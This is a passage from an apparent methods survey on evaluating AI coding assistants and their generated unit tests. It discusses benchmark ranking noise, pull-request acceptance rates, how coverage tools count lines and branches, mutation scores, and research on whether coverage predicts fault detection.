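Over-strict tests do not always change a ranking. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) studied 98 programming tasks from the SWE-Milestone benchmark. Parts of the code whose tests depended on an unstated name failed in 80.6% of the runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without that problem. Removing the affected tests left the ranking largely unchanged. The top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified probably changed places so easily because many had almost the same score.

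Ding also examined four other benchmarks and found that the problem depended on how the tasks were written. It affected at least a third of the tasks in benchmarks that took their descriptions from release notes or a language model's summaries, but almost none in benchmarks where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. Experimenters who write their own tasks can therefore avoid most false failures by checking that the prompt states every name, format and special case that the tests require.

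### Online judges and pull requests

For LeetCode problems, experimenters can use the website's verdict, as Nguyen and Nadi did. "Accepted" means that the program passed LeetCode's tests within the limits on time and memory. A correct program that is too slow therefore fails, which is misleading unless the task asks for efficient code. Experimenters also cannot add tests, and the same program may get a different verdict later if LeetCode changes its tests.

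Other researchers count how many of an agent's pull requests the maintainers accept. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from public GitHub projects, each with at least one review or comment from someone other than its creator. The agents date from between December 2024 and July 2025, so their scores don't show how current products perform. Codex had the highest acceptance rate at 77.9%, followed by Cursor (74.5%), Claude Code (71.9%), Copilot (68.0%) and Devin (61.6%).

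Acceptance also depended on the kind of change:

| Kind of change | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

An agent can therefore look better just because people give it easier work. Suppose two agents both have the acceptance rates in this table. If one does 80% documentation and 20% new features, maintainers will accept 78.9% of its pull requests. If the other does 20% documentation and 80% new features, they will accept 69.3%. The real agents did different mixes of work: bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's.

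Comparing agents on the same kind of change avoids much of this problem and can reverse their ranking. For pull requests that added or changed tests, Devin's acceptance rate was 64.7% and Codex's was 59.6%, although Codex's overall rate was 16 percentage points higher. This reversal could be due to chance, since only 6 of the 64 comparisons between pairs of agents were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and all six were for bug fixes or new features.

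For bug fixes, the choice of agent mattered more to acceptance than the kind of change, which Pinna and colleagues call a dominant factor. Maintainers accepted 83.0% of Codex's fixes and 45.6% of Devin's, a gap of 37 points. The gap between the most and least accepted kinds of change was 29 points.

Even for the same kind of change, a pull request's acceptance does not establish that its code is correct, so an experimenter still has to test merged code to know whether it works. Maintainers may reject working code because they do not want the feature or because someone else has already fixed the problem. They may also merge code with a bug that nobody noticed, and a documentation change may have no program behaviour to test. Reviewing habits probably differ as well, since Copilot's pull requests received an average of 4.9 reviews, compared with 1.4 for Codex's.

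## Measuring the correctness and coverage of generated tests

Experimenters grade generated tests by running them on a reference implementation and counting any test that fails as wrong. This method is reliable only if the reference implementation is correct. Beer and colleagues checked theirs by hand, which is feasible for twelve textbook algorithms. For code from real projects, experimenters usually have only the developers' version, which may contain bugs. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, assumed that 895 complex Java functions were correct as written. This is the convention in regression testing, where tests are meant to catch accidental changes to existing behaviour. But if one of those functions has a bug, a test that expects the intended result is counted as wrong, while one that expects the faulty result passes. *Large Language Models for Unit Test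 Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, calls the correctness of expected results a central challenge for this reason.

A failure also doesn't reveal what is wrong with the test. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, four models wrote 14,320 test files, of which 1,384 compiled but failed when they ran. In 623 of these, an assertion had the wrong expected result. Another 707 crashed with an unexpected error, and most of the rest timed out. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) traced some failures to badly prepared mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of the program, but found them difficult to separate from failures caused by a wrong assertion.

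### One wrong test spoils the suite

Beer and colleagues require every test in a suite to pass, which puts longer suites at a disadvantage. If each test is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, a suite of *n* tests is fully correct with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.85, the probability for a suite of five tests is 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44.

| Tests in the suite | Each test right 80% of the time | 85% | 90% |
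|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 61% | 73% |
| 5 | 33% | 44% | 59% |
| 10 | 11% | 20% | 35% |

An assistant that writes three tests and gets 80% of them right therefore scores 51%. One that writes ten tests and gets 90% of them right scores only 35%, even though it delivers nine correct tests on average, compared with 2.4 for the first.

A difference in suite length could explain Copilot's lead in the twelve-algorithm experiment. The prompts asked for at least three tests, so the assistants could write different numbers, and the paper does not report how many they wrote. If both assistants were equally reliable on individual tests and made mistakes independently, ChatGPT's suites would have to be 40% longer, for example 4.2 tests on average against 3, to produce the Java results of 37.5% for ChatGPT and 49.7% for Copilot. In Python, a third longer would be enough.

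The effect is weaker if mistakes come in clusters, which is likely. An assistant that gets every test wrong in 15% of its suites and makes no other mistakes scores 85% no matter how many tests it writes.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by requesting a fixed number of tests, or by also reporting the share of individual tests that pass. The second option works only if one bad test doesn't stop the others from running. In *Test Wars*, Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella (2025) put each test in its own file so that a single syntax error could not break the whole suite.

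### Counting lines and branches

Line coverage is the number of executable lines that ran divided by the number of all executable lines, and branch coverage is the same ratio for decision outcomes. Coverage.py, the tool Beer and colleagues used for Python, can also merge the two into one figure. Its formula in Coverage.py's *FAQ and other help* is

total coverage = (lines run + branches taken) / (all lines + all branches)

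Coverage.py counts five executable lines in the Python parcel function (the `def` line and the four lines of the body) and two branches. When the parcel is light, the function skips the line that raises the price to 8 euros.

| What the tests do | Lines | Branches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import the file, call nothing | 1/5 = 20% | 0/2 = 0% | 1/7 = 14% |
| Call `fee(3)` | 4/5 = 80% | 1/2 = 50% | 5/7 = 71% |
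| Call `fee(12)` | 5/5 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% | 6/7 = 86% |
| Call both | 5/5 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 7/7 = 100% |

The first row is above zero because Python runs the `def` line when it loads the file, as it does with `class` lines. A file can therefore have some coverage before anyone has written a test for it.

JaCoCo, the tool for the Java tests, measures compiled code. A Java compiler translates a program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and JaCoCo records which of them ran. Here is the parcel function in Java:

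```java
class Parcel {
    static int fee(int weight) {
        int cost = 5;
        if (weight > 10) {
            cost = 8;
        }
        return cost;
    }
}
```

The compiler turns the method into nine instructions and adds a three-instruction constructor, the code that creates a `Parcel` object. According to JaCoCo's *Coverage Counters*, such automatic constructors count like any other method. A test that calls `Parcel.fee(12)` runs the whole method but never creates a `Parcel`, so it covers 9 of 12 instructions, or 75%. The Python version of the same test covers 100% of the lines. Uncovered constructors may also have affected the twelve-algorithm experiment, since at least the Java prompt for Bellman–Ford specifies a static method, which tests can call without creating an object.

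The tools also count branches differently. Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* explains that the tool records which line runs after which, so an `if` normally has two branches. JaCoCo counts the branches in the bytecode. Suppose the higher price applied only to heavy express parcels, with the condition `weight > 10 and express`. Coverage.py would still count two branches, but compiled Java code checks the two parts separately, so JaCoCo would count four. A suite with one heavy and one light express parcel would get 100% in Python and 75% in Java, because it has no heavy parcel that is not express.

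In other cases JaCoCo counts fewer branches than a programmer might expect. It includes only `if` and `switch` decisions, so code that handles errors adds none. In the forum thread *Elements of branch coverage* (Alexandra and Hoffmann, 2026), JaCoCo's Marc Hoffmann says there is no simple way to match bytecode branches to the source code. Experimenters therefore cannot easily convert one tool's branch figure into the other's.

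### Averages and pooled totals

A Java class can contain inner classes, such as the `Edge` class in the Bellman–Ford task. JaCoCo reports coverage for these separately, and Beer and colleagues averaged the coverage of the main class and its inner classes. If they used a simple mean, a tiny class counts as much as a large one.

Suppose a suite runs 36 of the 40 instructions in the main class and none of the 4 in an inner class. Averaging the two classes' coverage, 90% and 0%, gives 45%, while pooling the instructions gives 36 of 44, or 82%. Averaging can also overstate coverage. If the suite runs 20 of the 40 instructions in the main class and all 4 in the inner class, the mean is 75% but the pooled figure is 55%.

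JaCoCo's reports pool the counts across packages. Its report on its own code shows 1,458 missed instructions out of 30,077, or 95% coverage. One package of examples reaches only 58%, but it barely affects the total because it is small.

The choice can determine which tool ranks first. Konstantinou and colleagues generated tests for six complete Java projects with several tools, all running GPT-4o mini. One tool, HITS, divides each method into parts and requests tests for each part. The simplest approach, which they call plain, requests tests for one method at a time and lets the model repair them up to five times.

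| Branch coverage | HITS | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six projects | 42.9% | 38.3% |
| All branches pooled | 29.5% | 35.3% |

HITS covered 79% of the branches in one project and 5% in another. The mean gives them equal weight, while the pooled figure gives more weight to projects with more branches. Either can be reasonable for whole projects, but it is hard to justify giving an inner class with four instructions the same weight as a larger class.

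### The gap between Java and Python

In the twelve-algorithm experiment, both assistants' tests had much higher coverage in Python than in Java, but the gap is hard to interpret because the coverage tools count differently. The definition lines that Python runs on import are too few to explain the gap. They would have to make up two thirds of all lines to raise ChatGPT's coverage from 58.8% to 85.9%, far more than in a sorting or search algorithm. Averaging over inner classes could have a larger effect, but it could have either raised or lowered the Java figures. A test that builds a graph creates `Edge` objects, so that inner class may have had high coverage and raised them. The reference implementations and prompts also differed between the languages.

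The coverage figures suggest that the Java measurements were at least partly responsible. Average coverage in Java hardly reached 60% for either assistant with any prompting approach, even those that included the code, while the best average in Python was 98%. It seems unlikely that an assistant that can see a textbook algorithm would leave two fifths of it untested in Java but almost none of it untested in Python.

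Experimenters could check this by writing the same test inputs in both languages and running them on equivalent implementations. Any difference in coverage would then come from the code or the tools.

Comparing the two assistants within one language is safer, since both sets of tests ran on the same reference implementation with the same tool. But ChatGPT led by only 1.6 points in Java, a gap small enough that pooling the instructions instead of averaging might change which assistant leads if one assistant's tests used the inner classes more often.

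### Suites that do not run

A test suite that does not compile has no coverage to measure. Experimenters can repair it, exclude it or give it a score of zero, and their choice changes what the reported coverage measures.

Suppose assistants A and B each write 100 test suites. Sixty of A's suites run as written and cover 90% of the code on average. The other 40 run only after someone repairs them, and then cover 60% on average. Ninety-five of B's suites run as written and cover 75% on average, and the other five also cover 75% after repair.

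| Treatment | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 78% | 75% |
| Exclude | 90% | 75% |
| Score as zero | 54% | 71% |

A leads B by 3 points if broken suites are repaired and by 15 if they are excluded, but trails by 17 if they score zero. B's score hardly changes because nearly all its suites run.

Repairing generated tests, as in the twelve-algorithm experiment, shows what a developer could get after fixing the syntax. Repair takes work, and the result depends on how much the person changes. Scoring failures as zero shows what an unattended system would get, but it can make a technical limit look like poor testing. When Abdullin and colleagues tested GPT-4, 1,229 of its 1,360 runs failed because the input was too long for the model, and its average line coverage was below 5%.

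Excluding test suites that fail shows how good the working suites are, but it may compare the assistants on different tasks. If assistant A's suites work mainly on easy tasks, its average covers mostly those tasks, while assistant B's average also includes hard ones. Shi and colleagues excluded test files that failed, then scored the rest for thoroughness. GPT-5.4's scores could therefore draw on 87% of its files, but Qwen3-Coder-30B's on only 35%.

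Leaving tests that don't run out of an average matters little if almost all of them run. *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (2026) describes a system that writes tests for firmware, the software built into hardware. Its tests compiled for 73 of 76 functions, so excluding the other three would make little difference. Tests from the paper's simpler baseline, a model without structured repair, compiled far less often, so an average over only the successes would be harder to interpret.

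A study can exclude a test and still count the code it should have tested. Konstantinou and colleagues removed every test that did not compile or pass but measured coverage over the complete projects, so code with no working test counted as uncovered. They removed many tests. When three models wrote tests for one method at a time, an average of 82% of the tests compiled and 59% passed, even after the models had tried to repair them.

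Some of the discarded tests may have been useful. If a test has one wrong number, a developer could fix it in seconds. In a real project, a test may also fail because the code has a bug, and a filter that keeps only passing tests would discard that test.

The clearest way to compare assistants is to report how often each one's test suites run, along with its average coverage, with broken suites counted as zero. A second coverage average, over only the tasks where both assistants produced a working suite, would show whether one assistant's working suites are more thorough.

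### Language models against older test generators

Programs could write unit tests long before language models could. Abdullin and colleagues compared GPT-4o with two such programs, EvoSuite and Kex. EvoSuite uses a search that starts with random tests, keeps and combines those that reach more of the code, changes them slightly, and repeats. Kex uses symbolic execution, which treats an input as an unknown, collects the conditions along a path through the code, and solves them. For the path that charges 8 euros, the condition is `weight > 10`, so any weight above 10, such as 11, is a suitable input.

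The tasks were 136 classes from 24 Java projects, chosen because developers had fixed a bug in each class in 2023. Each tool ran ten times per class. EvoSuite and Kex had two minutes per run, and GPT-4o, run through a tool called TestSpark, took two to three minutes on average.

| | EvoSuite | Kex | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that compiled | 97.3% | 99.99% | 58.0% |
| Average line coverage | 46.4% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
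| Average branch coverage | 34.9% | 24.7% | 24.6% |

EvoSuite had the highest average coverage, but its median branch coverage and GPT-4o's were only 4–6%, compared with 18.6% for Kex. EvoSuite and GPT-4o covered some classes very well and many others hardly at all.

GPT-4o's main weakness was generating code that did not compile. For some classes, Abdullin and colleagues found that all of GPT-4o's tests compiled and its coverage matched or exceeded that of the other tools. It did relatively well on code that processes text and worse on large classes that depended on many others in the project.

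According to the paper's summary, GPT-4o significantly outperformed the older tools in mutation score. This is true when the tools are compared class by class, and GPT-4o also had the highest median score, 6.3%. But EvoSuite had the highest average, 30.6%, and GPT-4o's tests did not reproduce any of the 136 bugs.

Test correctness is a poor basis for comparing a language model with EvoSuite. EvoSuite runs the code and records what it returns as the expected result, so its tests nearly always pass on that code. A language model usually has to work out the expected result by reading the code, as GPT-3.5 did for the shortest paths in a graph. EvoSuite's method is more reliable if the code is correct, but if the code has a bug, the tests that capture it will pass only if the bug remains.

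GPT-4o is now old, and newer research often combines the two methods or adds other tools. *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a tool called LLMSuite covered significantly more lines and branches than either EvoSuite or a language model alone. The libraries in that experiment process human language, so the result may not carry over to other software.

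### Coverage from wrong tests

A test stops at the first assertion that fails, so the coverage a wrong test adds depends on the order of its statements. Suppose a test first asserts that `fee(12)` equals 5, which is wrong, and then that `fee(3)` equals 5, which is right. The test never calls `fee(3)`, so it covers only one of `fee`'s two branches. If the assertions were swapped, the test would cover both branches but still fail.

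Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, show how much coverage can come from wrong tests. Their benchmark, ULT, contains 3,909 Python functions from a large collection of open-source code. Each function had to work without the rest of its project and have a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10, or roughly nine or more decisions. To reduce contamination, the researchers left out functions for which they found tests in the collection.

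In the ULT study, 12 open-weight models had to write five tests per function, one at a time, each different from the earlier ones. They did the same for TestEval, a set of 210 LeetCode programs, and for PLT, which combines the ULT functions with about 14,000 others that, unlike the ULT functions, have public tests. All the models, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, are now out of date.

| Average of 12 models, five tests per function | TestEval | PLT | ULT |
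|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 51.9% | 44.5% | 12.6% |
| Line coverage | 92.2% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Branch coverage | 82.0% | 40.1% | 30.2% |

(The paper's abstract gives 41.3% correct tests for ULT, but its table and results section give 12.6%.)

In the paper, Pass@k is the share of tests that are correct. Unlike the usual pass@k, it can fall as *k* grows. On TestEval, it fell from 57.7% for one test to 51.9% for five.

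The results for the first test alone show that wrong tests contributed to coverage. Only 12.7% of these tests were correct on ULT, yet line coverage was 36.2%. Even if every correct test had run its entire function, they would account for only 12.7 percentage points. Nearly all the rest, almost two thirds of the coverage, must have come from tests that failed.

A model can therefore have higher coverage than another while writing fewer correct tests. The largest DeepSeek-Coder model wrote a correct first test for 13.6% of the functions and Phi-4-mini for 8.5%, but Phi-4-mini had higher line coverage (35.7% against 30.0%). Counting only the coverage from passing tests, as Konstantinou and colleagues did, removes this advantage.

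Complexity made the ULT functions harder to test. One Qwen model's branch coverage fell from about 40% on the simplest functions to 2% on the most complex. But complexity does not explain the gap between ULT and the LeetCode programs, since the models also did much worse on ULT functions that were only as complex as the LeetCode programs.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between ULT and PLT to memorised tests. PLT includes all of ULT, so its average understates the difference between functions with and without public tests. If every function has equal weight, the models must have got about 53% of the tests right for functions with public tests, compared with 12.6% for those without. Memorisation may well have helped, but the experiment cannot separate it from another explanation, which is that developers tend to write tests for code that is easy to test. A function that returns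 a number is easier to check than one that reads files or depends on the current time, even if the two have the same complexity.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. Shi and colleagues took their Java functions from the same collection as ULT and selected them similarly. GPT-5.4, which already has several successors, wrote test files that failed or did not compile in 13.4% of its attempts, compared with 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Across all four models, only 4.4% of the files failed because of a wrong assertion, so wrong tests could inflate coverage much less than in ULT.

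## Whether higher coverage means finding more faults

Coverage records which code the tests ran, whether or not they checked the results. This Python function returns the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Suppose a test calls `largest([1, 2, 3])` and checks only that the result is a whole number. The call runs every line, and the `if` condition is false for 1 and true for 2 and 3, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. The test would still pass if the function returned the smallest number or always returned 0.

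### Four mutants and three test suites

Mutation testing measures how many deliberately introduced faults a test suite detects. A tool such as PIT for Java or Cosmic Ray for Python first checks that the suite passes on the original program. It then runs the suite on many slightly altered copies, called mutants. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it; otherwise, the mutant survives.

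The table compares three test suites for `largest`. The first has only the whole-number check. The weak suite asserts that `largest([1, 2, 3])` equals 3, and the strong suite also asserts that `largest([-4, -9])` equals -4.

| Change | Effect | Whole-number check | Weak suite | Strong suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `n > best` to `n < best` | Returns the smallest number | Survives | Killed | Killed |
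| `return best` to `return n` | Returns the last number | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `best = numbers[0]` to `best = 0` | Returns 0 if every number is negative | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `n > best` to `n >= best` | None | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| **Mutation score** | | **0%** | **25%** | **75%** |

All three suites have full line and branch coverage. Suites written by current models often reach full coverage too. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* that coverage was close to its maximum for every combination of model and prompt, although mutation scores differed.

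No test can kill the fourth mutant. With `>=`, the function sometimes replaces the best number so far with an equal one, which doesn't change the result. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and try to exclude such mutants from the score. Without it, the weak suite scores 1 out of 3 (33%) and the strong suite scores 100%.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives another example: a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one and stops when the counter `== 10`. Changing the condition to `>= 10` makes no difference because the counter reaches 10 before any larger number.

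No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so someone has to inspect the mutants that survive testing. Large programs have too many to inspect, so researchers often assume that a mutant is equivalent if the developers' complete test suite does not kill it. Inozemtseva and Holmes made this assumption and excluded between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants in each of their five programs.

The assumption hides gaps in the developers' tests. If the weak suite were a project's complete suite, the last three mutants in the table would count as equivalent and the suite would score 100%. This is less of a problem when experimenters compare assistants on the same function, because an equivalent mutant survives every assistant's tests and so doesn't change the assistants' ranking on that function.

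### The dispute over human-written tests

Researchers were already debating coverage when people wrote nearly all tests. A larger test suite usually runs more code and finds more faults, so coverage and the number of faults found can rise together even if coverage itself has little to do with finding faults. To separate the effect of coverage from that of size, researchers compared suites with the same number of tests.

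Inozemtseva and Holmes created 31,000 test suites by randomly selecting between 3 and 3,000 tests at a time from the developers' suites for five large Java programs. They compared each suite's coverage with its mutation score using a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 if the two always rise together. On their scale, a correlation below 0.4 is weak, 0.4 to 0.7 is moderate, and 0.7 to 0.9 is strong.

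Across suites of all sizes, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was between 0.79 and 0.95 in all five programs. Among suites of the same size, it was lower in every program, but by very different amounts. For Joda Time, a library for dates, it fell from about 0.85 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size.

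These figures use the raw mutation score, the share of all non-equivalent mutants that a suite kills. Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated a normalised score, which counts only mutants in code that the suite runs. Suppose suite A covers 50% of the code and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B covers 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, B has the higher raw score (42% against 40%), but A tests the code it reaches more thoroughly. When suite size was held constant, the normalised score generally had a weak correlation with coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find untested code but is a poor target for test suite quality.

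Mutation score has been suggested as a possible substitute for coverage, but its correlation with fault detection also weakens when test suite size is fixed. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) examined 231 real bugs from Java programs and 68 from C programs. The correlation between mutation score and detecting the bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when it was fixed.

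In the same experiment, high mutation scores were linked to better fault detection, even though differences among ordinary scores predicted little. Among suites of equal size, the 10% with the highest scores were significantly more likely than randomly chosen suites to detect 138 of the Java bugs and 59 of the C bugs. For those bugs, the average improvement was 11% in Java and 46% in C.

Other researchers had found stronger links. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real bugs and found that test suites that killed more mutants also detected more of the bugs, even after accounting for coverage. A study of 250 Java projects led by Rahul Gopinath found that statement coverage (much the same as line coverage) was strongly correlated with mutation score, and that adding suite size did not improve predictions of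 that score.

Several researchers from both sides, including Holmes, Gopinath and Just, later examined the contradiction together in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen et al., 2020). They argue that random suites of a fixed size are a poor model of testing, because developers write tests to check a feature or reproduce a bug, not to reach a certain number of tests.

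They also found that the correlation between a test suite's score and whether it detects a particular bug cannot normally reach 1, because detection is a yes-or-no result. If half of the suites detect the bug and the scores follow a normal distribution, the maximum correlation is about 0.8. The maximum is lower when detection is very common or very rare.

For one bug, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detected the fault. A random suite with 10% of the tests misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%, so about 91% of such suites detect the fault. At that detection rate, the correlation between mutation score and fault detection can be at most 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.31, which is weak on the usual scale but more than half of the maximum. Larger suites nearly always detect the fault, which pushes the correlation towards zero even if mutation score is informative.

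This explains part of the drop that Papadakis and colleagues found. It does not explain Inozemtseva and Holmes's results, because their outcome was a mutation score rather than a single bug. The objection to random selection, however, applies to both experiments.

Chen and colleagues then tried a more realistic selection on the same 231 Java bugs. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept each one only if it covered new code or, in a second version, only if it killed a new mutant. Both methods selected tests that found more bugs than the same number chosen at random. Selecting for coverage worked at least as well as selecting for mutants until no remaining test added coverage. After that, continuing with mutants worked best. Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide for adding tests, but a weaker basis for judging a finished suite.

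### The replication with generated tests

Unlike the developers in these studies, a language model usually reads the code and produces a complete test suite for one method. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, therefore used generated tests to repeat the two studies that had questioned coverage and mutation score.

The experiment used 318 Java methods from 17 open-source projects, each with a real bug that developers had later fixed. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, wrote tests for both the buggy and the fixed versions. Two of the models ran both with and without reasoning, which made 13 settings and produced 8,268 test suites containing 101,123 tests. Newer models have since replaced all eleven.

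A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one. For the main analysis, the models wrote their tests from the fixed version, as in regression testing.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlations in three ways. They used random groups of 100 suites drawn from all the models together, random groups of 100 suites drawn from one model at a time, and the average results for each of the 13 settings.

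| Correlation with the share of bugs detected | All models together | Within one model | Across the 13 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.37 | Typically below 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Branch coverage | 0.39 | Typically below 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.48 | Weak | 0.86 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.51 | Weak | 0.49 (not significant) |

Models whose tests covered more branches generally found more bugs. Across the settings, average branch coverage correlated with bug detection at *r* = 0.861, nearly the same as raw mutation score (0.863), so the much slower mutation tests would have added little to a ranking of these models.

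Within one model, coverage was only weakly correlated with finding faults. If a model's tests covered 95% of one method and 70% of another, they were hardly more likely to catch the fault in the first. Each model wrote only one suite per version of a method, so groups of suites from the same model differ in which methods they test. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether more thorough tests for the same method would catch more faults.

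Coverage and bug detection are strongly linked across models, probably because a model that understands code well can both reach more branches and work out better assertions. If so, coverage is a sign of a capable model but not the reason it finds bugs, and a prompt that raises coverage may not improve bug detection.

Suite size mattered much less than in the older studies. The number of tests was only weakly correlated with bug detection. When Zhao and colleagues kept 3, 5 or 10 tests per suite, the correlation between branch coverage and bug detection across settings was 0.68, 0.86 and 0.86 respectively. They suggest this is because each suite was written for one method, so its size partly reflects how much there is to test. In the older studies, a larger suite was a larger random selection of tests from the whole project.

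The main weakness is that the highest correlations are based on only 13 data points. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.96 for the 0.861 correlation. That interval is optimistic because it treats the settings as independent, although two models appear twice. Branch coverage also had the strongest correlation of the three coverage measures, and the best of several results tends to be partly luck.

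The correlation also depends on how coverage is averaged. It was 0.861 when every method had equal weight, but when Zhao and colleagues pooled all branches instead, it fell to 0.54 and was no longer significant.

### When the code is already wrong

Developers also write tests to find bugs already in the code. When the models received the buggy version, coverage correlated weakly with bug detection in all three analyses, including the one across models.

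`StringUtils.equals`, one of the 318 methods, shows why. This method from the Apache Commons Lang library should return true if two pieces of text have the same content. Java has several types for text, including `String` and `StringBuilder`, and the fixed version compares the characters whatever the type. The buggy version uses a comparison that returns false whenever the second text is not a `String`, even if both texts are "abc".

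A model given the fixed version of the code wrote a test asserting that "abc" and a `StringBuilder` containing "abc" are equal. Given the buggy version, the same model used the same inputs but asserted that the two are *not* equal. That test passes on the buggy code and would fail once the bug was fixed. Both tests run the faulty line, so coverage doesn't show that the second test's expected result is wrong.

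Mutation score can't show whether a test suite finds existing bugs either, because mutation tools require tests that pass on the original program, and a test that exposes an existing bug fails on it.

A model can find more faults when it has information about what the code should do. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tests for 29 real Python bugs with access to material such as the bug description and the developers' fix. Its tests detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests detected 5 (17%). Line coverage was similar, averaging 88.5% for the model's tests and 84.8% for the human-written tests across these bugs and 23 other tasks.

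This comparison is weak evidence about whether models write better tests than people, because only the model had information about which bug to look for. It shows that two sets of tests with similar coverage can differ greatly in the bugs they find. Vathana and colleagues think tests like the model's are most useful when a developer fixes a bug, because the description and the fix are available then and the test can prevent the bug from returning.

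### Inputs and results that tests leave out

A high coverage or mutation score also doesn't show which situations the tests have missed. Shi and colleagues looked for these gaps in 14,320 test files that four models, prompted in four different ways, wrote for complex Java functions. Of these files, 19.7% did not compile or failed when they ran. Another 7.5% were placeholders from one of the tools, with a single assertion that true is true. The researchers removed these and a few unclassified cases, then applied three measures to the remaining 72.1%.

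**Boundary-Value Adequacy** looks at the inputs. For each parameter, the software lists special values that a test should try:

- null (no object at all) for parameters that hold objects
- an empty value for text and lists
- zero and a negative number for numeric parameters
- both true and false for parameters with only those two values
- values below, at and above any constant that the code compares the parameter with

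The score is the share of these values that the tests supply, averaged over the parameters. The Java version of the parcel function, which charges 8 euros above 10 kilograms and 5 euros otherwise, has five such values: zero, a negative weight, and weights below, at and above 10 kilograms. Testing the Python version with parcels of 3, 10 and 12 kilograms was enough for full coverage and a mutation score of 100%, but those weights supply only three of the five values, so the suite scores 60% on this measure.

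**Control-Flow Adequacy** measures whether the tests fail when the program takes the wrong path. The software makes each `if` condition always true and then always false, and gives half a point for each change that the tests detect. It also empties blocks of code that handle errors or special cases. A single test with a 12-kilogram parcel fails if the function always charges 5 euros but passes if it always charges 8, so the test scores 0.5.

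**Oracle Strength** measures whether the assertions detect wrong results. The software changes a result that the tests have reached, for example by adding 1 to the returned price, and gives a point only if the change makes an assertion fail. A test that checks for exactly 8 euros gets the point, but one that only checks for a positive price does not. Ordinary mutation scores may also count a mutant as killed when the program crashes, even if no assertion checked the result.

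The models did well with values that are obvious from the code or the parameter's type. They tried true and false in more than 93% of the cases where these applied, but null in only 34.8%, negative numbers in 23.8% and empty values in 38.8%. The last three categories made up about three quarters of all the special values on the list. Negative and empty inputs were also among the most neglected in a separate set of 700 simpler functions, so code complexity cannot fully explain these gaps.

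The tests may contain some of the inputs reported as missing, because the software could not work out the value of 29.3% of the arguments and did not count them. This happened, for example, when a test calculated an argument in several steps. GPT-5.4 also did much better than the average when the researchers showed it which mutants its first tests had missed. It then tried null in 69% of cases, negative numbers in 62% and empty values in 55%.

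Shi and colleagues give an example of how a coverage measure can miss an untested input. The condition `obj == null || obj.isEmpty()` is true for an empty string and false for any other string, so two tests can produce both outcomes without trying null. JaCoCo would report three of four branches covered, but a tool that counts only the outcomes of the whole `if` would report 100%.

The tests were weakest on error handling. The average Control-Flow Adequacy score was 0.10 for error-handling blocks and 0.45 for `if` conditions. Oracle Strength was higher, at 0.84 for returned values and 0.63 for errors that a function is supposed to raise. But when a function returned an object, the tests often checked little more than that it existed. In one group of 163 cases where the software changed the object's contents, the tests detected only a third of the changes.

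Developers can use these measures to see what to add to their tests, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether suites with higher scores find more real bugs. Some of the missing inputs may not matter. For example, the parcel task doesn't define the correct result for a negative weight, so a test for one could only use whatever the function currently returns as the expected result.

### When coverage is a fair yardstick

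Coverage is a reasonable way to compare assistants if they write tests for code that is known to be correct and the tests are meant to catch later mistakes. Experimenters should then use branch coverage, measure it with the same tool on the same reference implementations, and average it over many tasks. Coverage does not fairly measure how well assistants find bugs in the code they are given. To measure that, experimenters need code with known bugs and a fixed version to check the tests against.

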